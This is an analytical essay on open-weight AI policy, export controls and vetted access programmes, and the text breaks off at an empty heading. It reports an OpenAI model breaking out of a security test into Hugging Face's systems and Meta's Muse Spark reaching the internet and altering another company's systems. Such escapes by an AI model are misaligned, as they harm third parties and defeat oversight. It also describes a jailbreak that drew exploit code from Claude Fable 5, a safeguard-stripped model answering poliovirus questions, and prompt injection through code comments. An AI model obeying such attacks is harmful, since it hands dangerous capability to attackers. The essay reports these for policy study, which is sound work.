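The Manhattan Institute, a think tank in New York, wants to use antitrust law to get the weights of American models published. The law bars competitors from colluding, and AI companies complain that it also discourages them from working together on security. According to Just Security, the law is so unclear that in-house lawyers won't let researchers directly contact their counterparts at other companies. The leading developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour, a provision that would protect such cooperation from legal penalties.

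The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), by Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, proposes granting the request conditionally. A company that claimed the protection could cooperate with its competitors on safety and on preventing theft and unauthorised distillation of their models. In return, it would have to publish capable open-weight versions of its own models on a predictable schedule. Each version would have to pass risk testing by independent evaluators before release.

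The schedule is there because American companies currently publish weights whenever they choose, so software developers can't plan around the next release and often start with Chinese models instead. Publication would also hold down prices, because any company with servers can host an open model, and competition between hosts pushes the price towards the cost of the computing.

This proposal is more careful than a general right to publish, since a model that failed its tests would stay closed. But it depends heavily on the tests. A strict evaluator might delay releases so often that developers could no longer rely on the schedule, while a lenient one might approve a dangerous model that nobody could recall. Companies would also have to value legal protection for cooperation more than secrecy. Many keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation, and publishing the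 weights gives a competitor the model itself.

### Measured benefits and claimed benefits

The best count of who uses open weights comes from Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, which describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Its author compiled the index with Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Fifty of the projects are building language models, and 40 of those disclose how. Nineteen build on an existing open model, 17 start from scratch and 4 do both, so 23 of the 40 (about 58 percent) rely on open weights at least partly. This is solid evidence that governments find open weights useful, though it doesn't show whether the resulting models are good or how many people use them.

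Commercial use is harder to interpret. Hall cites a Mozilla report that in August 2026, seven of the ten models that processed the most text on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for AI models, were Chinese and open-weight. But OpenRouter's customers mostly send requests to models on someone else's servers. They benefit from low prices and a choice of hosts, while the privacy and permanence that supporters emphasise come from running the weights oneself. The ranking also leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

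Gomes adds that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them adapted from earlier ones. That suggests a lot of experimentation, though one developer can upload dozens of models, and some models may have no users.

These figures all measure adoption. They don't show how many people in poorer countries run open models themselves, or whether using the models helped a clinic treat more patients or a company suffer fewer attacks. Supporters may well be right about those benefits, but for now they are inferring them from adoption.

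### The Hugging Face breach

The most prominent example of defence with an open model comes from Hugging Face. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. The company first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked them from analysing some of the malicious code, so it used the open model GLM-5.2 instead.

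Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated. He thinks attackers move faster than defenders, since a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. He concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

According to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026), GLM-5.2 helped with the forensic review after Hugging Face's security team had contained the intrusion, so it did not stop the attack. Because a good investigation can prevent later attacks, the episode gives Delangue some support, but it does not come close to showing that millions of attacks were prevented. It is better evidence that blanket refusals hurt defenders. A hosted model with fewer blocks might have worked as well if Hugging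 Face had already had vetted access to one.

Papadatos's point is strongest for organisations that, unlike Hugging Face, have few engineers who can set up a model in an emergency. A hospital would probably have to wait for a security company to build the model into a product, then buy and install it, while a criminal group can download the weights and start using them.

But hospitals would be slow to install fixes from a closed model too. His argument is therefore about what attackers gain from publication, and it is compatible with releasing open models that have little offensive use. Mistral, a French company, has released one such model, Shieldstral, which screens text and images for violations of rules written in plain language. Cisco's Antares models, which search code for vulnerabilities, fit that description less well because an attacker could run the same search.

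### Whether open weights secure independence

A downloaded model keeps working if its developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or falls out with the user's government. But it won't improve unless someone works on it. Techstrong TV's *When the Have-Nots Become the Haves* compares such models with ordinary open-source software. When HashiCorp changed the licence of its program Terraform, outside programmers developed their own version, OpenTofu, from the existing code. People who hold only a model's weights can adapt it, but they lack the training data, software and experience to build its successor.

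They therefore depend on developers continuing to publish, and most of the strongest open models come from a handful of Chinese companies. China has had practical reasons to support publication. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that open weights help to offset China's shortage of computing power, give domestic chipmakers a model to optimise for, and let government and military users work offline with classified data. Beijing could keep the last two benefits while sharing the strongest weights only within China.

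China's commerce ministry met with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in summer 2026 to discuss restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that observers had been predicting a clampdown since early 2025, but the open releases continued. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, still expects that the most powerful Chinese models won't stay freely downloadable.

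On 16 October the Chinese government published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. The state newspaper Global Times reported in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the draft would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. It would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, that open-source exports would get simplified licences, and that anything already public would be exempt. The ministry accepted comments until 15 November.

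In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (CNAS, 2026), Chilukuri sees the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open models. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but isn't doing so. The two readings are compatible, and the second is enough to worry a government whose plans depend on the next Chinese release.

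AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. If the final rules keep that exemption, foreigners could use a restricted Chinese model on the developer's servers but could not hold its weights. A ministry that chose Chinese models to avoid depending on an American company's servers could then end up depending on a Chinese company's.

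Even a country that already has the weights may rely on Chinese suppliers for the technology around them. An article in Lawfare compares open weights to the subsidised equipment that Chinese companies used to enter foreign telephone markets. Ethiopia came to depend on its network, and regained some bargaining power only after years and with a rival Chinese supplier. The models can also have security problems. The Manhattan Institute cites independent tests in which Chinese models were far easier to hijack than American ones, and in which several wrote less secure code for some users than for others.

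More suppliers would reduce dependence on China, which is a good argument for the American releases that Hedlin and the Manhattan Institute want. Washington could still block a future release, as its order to Anthropic suggests. The 17 national projects training models from scratch are spending more, but they should end up with the data, code and staff to build the next version themselves.

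## The case for legal limits on who may obtain a model

Supporters of legal limits argue that developers shouldn't decide alone whether to publish a model's weights, because publication is permanent, a feature that supporters of open release value.

Supporters of legal limits start with the size of the worst possible harms. When an ordinary product injures someone, a court can order the manufacturer to pay. But a company worth $10 billion that contributed to $1 trillion of damage could pay for at most 1 percent of it, and no payment compensates the dead. The developer gains customers and prestige from a release, while other people bear most of the risk. Copies of a released model also stay in circulation, so regulators have to act before the release rather than wait for evidence of harm and order a recall, as they would with a faulty car.

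The argument is strongest for biology. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, chief executive Dario Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, but that defending against it would take years even if everything went well. A software company can send out a fix much faster. Amodei therefore rejects the industry letter's assumption that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

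A promise not to publish anything dangerous would bind only the developer that made it, and that developer could later change its mind. Governments don't rely on such promises to secure the last stocks of smallpox virus, which WHO inspects.

*US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives an example of how much currently depends on the developer's choice. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this in August 2026, about four weeks after making the model publicly available. It also planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would apparently exempt that version from the US government's safety review.

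MacCarthy doesn't want to ban open models as a class. Neither does Anthropic, although it was the most prominent company missing from the industry letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Both want mandatory safety testing for highly capable models, open or closed. MacCarthy adds that tests are ineffective unless the government can ban a model that fails.

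Some American officials have considered restricting models based on where they come from rather than what they can do. Lawfare describes talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Amodei objects that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

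### Where each law can be enforced

| Legal tool | Whom it binds | When it can work | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence or mandatory test, with a ban on models that fail | The developer | Before the weights leave the developer | Developers outside the country's reach |
| Duty to remove banned weights | Sites that host model files | After publication | Copies that people already hold or share privately |
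| Duty to refuse banned models | Companies that rent out computing power | Whenever someone runs the model on rented chips | Privately owned chips, foreign providers and models the provider doesn't recognise |
| Export control | Whoever sends the weights, or possibly access to them, to foreigners | Before publication, or while the model stays on the developer's servers | Published copies, and misuse by the country's own citizens |

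Requiring a licence before release is the only one of these tools that can prevent copies from existing. It would resemble Britain's rule that a high-containment laboratory needs central approval, except that a regulator can later inspect the laboratory, refuse to renew its licence and close it. The decision to approve a release of weights is made only once, so the regulator has to anticipate what users will do with the model for years afterward.

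The test would also have to cover versions that users have altered. MacCarthy describes a demonstration in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, by adapting them or training another model on their answers. This reply is weak because a company hosting a closed model can close the user's account or refuse to adapt the model. A better reply is that evaluators should remove an open model's safeguards themselves before deciding whether it is safe to publish.

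A licence can allow partial access to a model. Özcan and colleagues propose several tiers of release, with the permitted degree of openness depending on a risk assessment. California nearly adopted a stricter rule in SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers of the largest models to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* cites SB 1047 as an example of a proposal to limit the distribution of open models. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024. The following year California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans but doesn't let the state block a release.

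American licensing would also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. In a similar case in 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that requiring export licences for encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

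### Whether a ban works if copies move abroad

The usual objection to banning a published model is that people around the world copy the weights within minutes. Law-abiding American companies and researchers would lose the model, while attackers abroad could still download it.

MacCarthy thinks this exaggerates how easily attackers could get and use a banned model. Most people find weights on a large site such as Hugging Face, and many run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. American law can reach all four companies. Gun and copyright laws don't stop every offender either, but governments still find them worth having. A ban would push a dangerous model into the same underground market as stolen credit cards, which ordinary businesses avoid. Even Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which calls for the government to abandon export controls, says that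 companies providing access to models are often best placed to act.

How well a ban works depends on the attacker. It would probably stop some casual attackers, who may not know where else to look or how to set up a large model. A state or an organised criminal group could keep a copy from before the ban or get one from a foreign site. A ban would work very well against ordinary companies, but most of them are not the threat it is meant to address.

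Cloud companies are a less reliable point of enforcement than hosting sites. A provider can easily remove a banned model from its own catalogue, but it may not notice if a customer uploads the weights under another name. Small models can run without a cloud provider, though the largest require expensive hardware, which limits where they can run.

A different objection, from another article in Just Security, is that export controls on open models would force developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads one. This would end open access as people now understand it and do little about domestic misuse. Supporters of a ban can accept that it would end open access to a model that has failed a serious safety test, since that is its purpose. The objection is stronger against controls on models that nobody has shown to be dangerous.

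MacCarthy concedes that American law can't easily reach foreign developers and data centres, so he proposes cooperating with China. He wants the United States to make its safety rules a condition of selling any model in the American market, which would give it something to bargain with. Amodei also thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit from it. There is some evidence that Beijing might be interested, though it falls far short of an agreement to take down a Chinese model for failing an American test. Webster points out that when Xi Jinping encouraged open-source AI in July 2026, he also called for "security and controllability", and concludes that China hasn't yet settled how to balance them.

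Legal limits are therefore most promising before publication and within the developer's own country. Khawam (2026) reaches a similar view of export controls in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. He thinks they can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The order that cut off Anthropic's customers in June 2026 used export law to restrict a frontier model, though a hosted one. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but only Fable 5, the version with strong safeguards, was available to the public. Mythos 5 went to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for network defenders.

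Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive passed the information to the government, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter requiring it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department sent the letter. Anthropic then legally needed a licence to give any foreign national access.

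The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers the same day. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June a second letter partly lifted the restriction on Mythos 5, allowing named organisations, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use it again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on the same day another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials.

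Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations, as it had been before the order.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that the company trained before restoring access to the model. The classifier is a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests or answers. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and Fable 5 passed blocked requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. However, it also raised more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. CyberScoop expected the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work.

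Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside computing power for government research. It began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a jailbreak is. The rating would depend on how much capability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

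### The government's reason and Anthropic's objection

The government never gave a full public explanation. The first letter cited national security without specifying the concern. According to Mayer Brown, the letter's legal grounds included an unacceptable risk that the models would reach foreign military-intelligence services. Fortune (2026) reported that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests.

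Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said the jailbreak was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In later tests, every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic argued that if every developer had to recall models over such findings, nearly all new releases would stop. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

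Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion about its own product, but its account is still the more detailed one, and the government hasn't published evidence against it. Anthropic also reports that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. That makes it harder to see why any weakness in the old ones justified a worldwide suspension.

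The best defence of the order is that officials had to act before they knew how serious the jailbreak was. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared the same underlying model, so a broader jailbreak could have given the public some of the strongest offensive abilities available. Access to a hosted model can also be restored after the investigation. These reasons justify a brief pause better than eighteen days of controls, especially since the order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders who had never needed the jailbreak.

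### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends such letters to American companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The department had never sent one this broad.

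Anthropic's weights never left its control, and Commerce had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export if no code or technology is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website when the order arrived. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked the power. AsiaOne reported that China's October draft exempts access through programming interfaces, which is consistent with the older American view.

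The order also relied on the American concept of a "deemed export", under which showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. If this applies to chatbots, a Canadian in Texas who asks Fable 5 for help with a spreadsheet has received an export. The military-intelligence rule that Commerce cited covers particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order applied to people of every foreign nationality. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

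### What the order could and could not control

Nationality is a poor basis for controlling a service with hundreds of millions of users. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, but not their nationality. Many people reach a model through an employer or another company's product, so the developer may not know who they are. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls for assessing users' nationality. Within two weeks, Commerce largely dropped the nationality test for Mythos 5 by approving named organisations together with their foreign staff.

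But the order worked within hours against a hosted model. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the same order could only have stopped the company from distributing more copies. Kimi K2.7, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws, stayed available throughout.

Export controls are easiest to enforce against companies that keep their weights private and can already monitor their users. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that monitoring and puts the model largely beyond the reach of a later order. To avoid rewarding this less cautious choice, a law meant to reduce proliferation would have to apply before publication.

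### The law on open weights in late 2026

American federal law doesn't require a general licence to publish model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration created an export classification for the weights of the most powerful closed models, but excluded published weights. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and a new regulation formally removed the classification on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That regulation mainly concerns remote access to advanced chips.

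The government's safety review for new models is voluntary and apparently excludes open ones. MacCarthy calls it voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls. The Commerce Department could perhaps send an is-informed letter to an American developer about to publish a dangerous model, but a court might well see that as a restraint on speech.

The European Union regulates open models under its AI Act, which neither bans them nor requires approval before release. The Act exempts some of them from part of its rules for general-purpose models, meaning those that can do many different tasks. To qualify, a model has to meet four conditions:

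- Its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require separate permission above a certain number of users.
- The developer publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use.
- The developer doesn't charge for the model or otherwise make money from providing it, for example by requiring users to hand over personal data.
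- The model doesn't pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for possible large-scale harm from the most capable models.

A developer that meets these conditions doesn't have to prepare the Act's technical documentation for regulators and for companies building on the model. If the developer is outside the EU, it also doesn't have to appoint a representative there. Wherever it is based, it must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

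The last condition matters most for dangerous capabilities. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. A developer can contest this, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 for its largest Llama 3.1 model, nearly four times the threshold. Developers of models classed as a systemic risk have to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights.

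The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the model's weights had been openly released, a recall would affect only the developer's own copy.

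## The case for vetted and staged access

A ban on publishing a model's weights has to take effect before anyone downloads them. To avoid making such a large decision all at once, supporters of vetted and staged access want developers to keep the weights on their own servers and widen access gradually, depending on who is asking, what they want to do, and how long ago the capability first appeared.

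The user's identity and purpose both matter. A power company's security team and a criminal may send the same request, and someone with good reason to test their own network doesn't need help with extortion. Timing also matters, because a new capability is most useful to attackers before defenders have fixed the flaws it exposes. Once anyone can download an equivalent, withholding the original mostly hurts defenders. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. It wanted defenders to use that time, though it may not be enough.

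### Project Glasswing from April to October 2026

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Most of them make or maintain software that many organisations run, so one fix can protect many people. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI was then finalising a similar model for a similarly limited release.

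On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. It chose organisations by how much damage an attack on them would do, which tends to favour large ones over those that most need help.

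Anthropic also wrote in June that, as far as it knew, no developer had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to the public. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 publicly, with blocks on high-risk requests. An Anthropic manager told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative, so the blocks would also stop some legitimate security work. Amazon's researchers then found a jailbreak. It may have been narrow, but staged access depends on the developer judging correctly when each stage is safe, and Anthropic changed its judgement quickly.

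In August the company began building Mythos 5 into security products and announced that it would verify more defenders. On 6 October it divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers, all of which include its latest Mythos models:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware, responding to attacks and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.
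- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to test them. It allows up to 75 users and covers writing exploits. Applicants need evidence of past work, and they have to confirm that they run background checks on staff.
- **Specialized Access** allows up to 25 users to test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews each new application with the US government. Project Glasswing's existing members move into this tier.

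Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and mass destruction of data in every tier. Within six months, access to its Mythos models had widened from chosen organisations to any researcher who could pay for an account and pass the checks, at least for defensive work.

### Receiving a patch without prompting the model

Many hospitals and water companies don't have staff who could make good use of Mythos 5 directly, but they could use a product that finds and repairs flaws, such as Anthropic's Claude Security. The customer selects a code repository but never types an instruction to Mythos 5. The model scans the code, and the customer receives a list of suspected flaws, each with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix. A person has to approve every patch.

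Security companies can offer output-only access in two ways under Anthropic's rules. In a managed service, the company's staff use the model on a client's systems and hand over finished work, such as a report or repaired code. In a "constrained product", software runs the model in the background for a fixed task. Anthropic accepts applications for both, but not yet for products whose customers can prompt the model.

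This arrangement has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic intends customers to scan code they own, but an attacker with a business account could submit a widely used open-source program as their own and get back a list of its flaws ranked by severity. Second, the model reads the code as text, so an instruction hidden in a comment might work as a prompt. Anthropic says that it and its partners check that the model stays within its task. Identity checks and records of what each customer submits would probably do more to stop people from scanning others' code than the lack of a prompt box does.

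### OpenAI's programmes for security and biology

OpenAI's programme for security work, Trusted Access for Cyber, predates Project Glasswing and is now called Daybreak. It has a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for advanced testing. OpenAI runs two separate programmes for biology. One gives approved institutions access to its general models for biological research, under terms set out in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The other offers GPT-Rosalind, a model built for the life sciences.

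| Programme | Who may apply | What OpenAI checks | What stays blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Adults, businesses and governments | Identity and planned work; individuals also need a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals on the newest models; use on behalf of customers |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | The organisation, its security skills and its planned work | GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, without separate approval; use on behalf of customers |
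| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, a research purpose that fits the institution, and controls on its own staff | Any use outside the approved application |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations doing life-science research or public-health work | Legitimate research, security and internal oversight | The model itself, for everyone outside the programme |

Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals applying to the cyber programme must also show government identification. Even approved users still have some requests refused.

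Daybreak uses the age of a model as a rough guide to who should have it. According to OpenAI, Blue users get fewer refusals on older models such as GPT-5.5. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for them, and only organisations with Red approval can relax those. Anthropic does the opposite, giving its lowest tier the newest models but limiting the kinds of work they will help with. A defender facing attackers who have the latest tools would probably prefer Anthropic's approach, but OpenAI's is safer if an impostor gets through the checks.

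GPT-Rosalind's first customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*. OpenAI later extended access to some American and allied government bodies and to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine development. It also sponsors access for groups building defences, such as Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to catch dangerous ones. Qualified applicants worldwide can apply for that sponsorship, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

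The biology programmes admit only organisations, which can provide supervision that a lone researcher lacks. An organisation using the general models has to review who has access, name someone to watch for insider threats, and tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. The reporting rule relies on the organisation to report itself, as American laboratory rules did when Texas A&M failed to tell the CDC about its brucellosis case. But OpenAI runs the model on its own servers, so it can also look for misuse itself, as far as its terms allow.

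A head start is also worth less in biology, where defences usually take years to develop.

### What Project Glasswing's participants found

The figure of more than 10,000 serious flaws covers the partners' own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

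Outsiders can check the open-source results more easily, because Anthropic scans those projects itself and publishes a ledger of what it reports. By 2 November its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and external reviewers had confirmed 6,009 (94 percent) of the 6,376 they had examined, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

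The model was less reliable at judging how serious the flaws were. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had scored. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. If the partners' private results have a similar gap, the 10,000 figure is much too high, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

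*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, Glasswing's most persistent critic, found that seven months of work had led to only 217 fixes. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) replies that the public ledger covers only flaws Anthropic reports to open-source projects, and leaves out those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. KIberblick is right, since Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes alone exceed Garrity's total.

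Even for open-source software, the number of patched flaws depends on which list is used. By late November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Differences in record-keeping probably explain some of the gap between this figure and 217, since Garrity found in September that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its ledger listed 202. On either count, most of the confirmed flaws still had no recorded fix.

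Maintainers will soon have less time to fix the software flaws that Anthropic reports to them. From January 2027, Anthropic plans to wait 30 days before disclosing a serious flaw publicly, instead of the usual 90, and 45 days before disclosing any other (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026).

### Tying openness to tested risk

Project Glasswing does not give participants the weights. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes extending staged access to the weights themselves. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a frontier model crossed a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it, much as biologists apply for genetic and medical data from UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that does not give them the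 weights.

AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests. Özcan and colleagues suggest using safety cases, in which a developer states exactly what it believes is safe and gives its evidence and reasoning. At present each developer decides for itself. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help someone make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's openly downloadable R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that those benchmarks don't measure weapons risk. R1 may therefore have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but there was no common test to show whether it was.

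Verified downloads are the weakest part of the proposal. Leaking a model's weights permanently gives everyone the whole capability, whereas leaking medical records harms the people in them. If a thousand laboratories hold copies, the weights are only as secure as they are at the most careless laboratory. The early leak of Stable Diffusion shows how soon this can happen. Sandboxes avoid this problem, and with good enough tools they could probably support much of the same research.

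Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They think this may be the safest course, especially if governments and experts in many countries agree to it.

### Private companies as gatekeepers

Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios, which calls Anthropic and OpenAI the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity. Both companies can refuse an applicant or withdraw access largely as they see fit. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed identity check or explain what caused it. An applicant rejected from Anthropic's programme can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic.

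Anthropic publishes its reasons for refusing organisations. It considers the laws where they operate, the risk that someone could force them to hand over access, and whether they mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible concerns, but they leave a lot to the company's judgement. Anthropic could refuse an honest security firm because of the country it works in.

Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run projects like this one. For now, the main outside check is the US government's role in reviewing the top tier. That makes the decisions somewhat more accountable to Americans but offers little to a foreign utility, which now needs an American company's approval and the American government's goodwill. After the export order of June 2026, foreign customers have good reason to worry about both.

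### Small defenders and poorer countries

In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. Project Glasswing then had about 200 members, or about one in a thousand of those who would need access, even if they numbered only 200,000.

The best reply is that software fixes reach far more people than access to the model does. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing fake website for a bank. Fixing it protects people even in countries with no Glasswing member, once their devices get the update. But fixes to shared software like wolfSSL don't repair flaws in software that a ministry or hospital wrote for itself.

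Anthropic offers open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). Maintainers still have to work out which reports are right. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity points out that curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Checking the results of a free scan can therefore take a volunteer a good deal of time.

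Individuals can now apply for the lower tiers, which helps independent researchers in particular. They still have to pay for an account and prove their identity. OpenAI's programme also requires a hardware key and isn't available in every region. These barriers are small for a consultant in London, but in a poorer country they may make a free open model look like the better choice, even if it is less capable.

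### Checking the claimed danger

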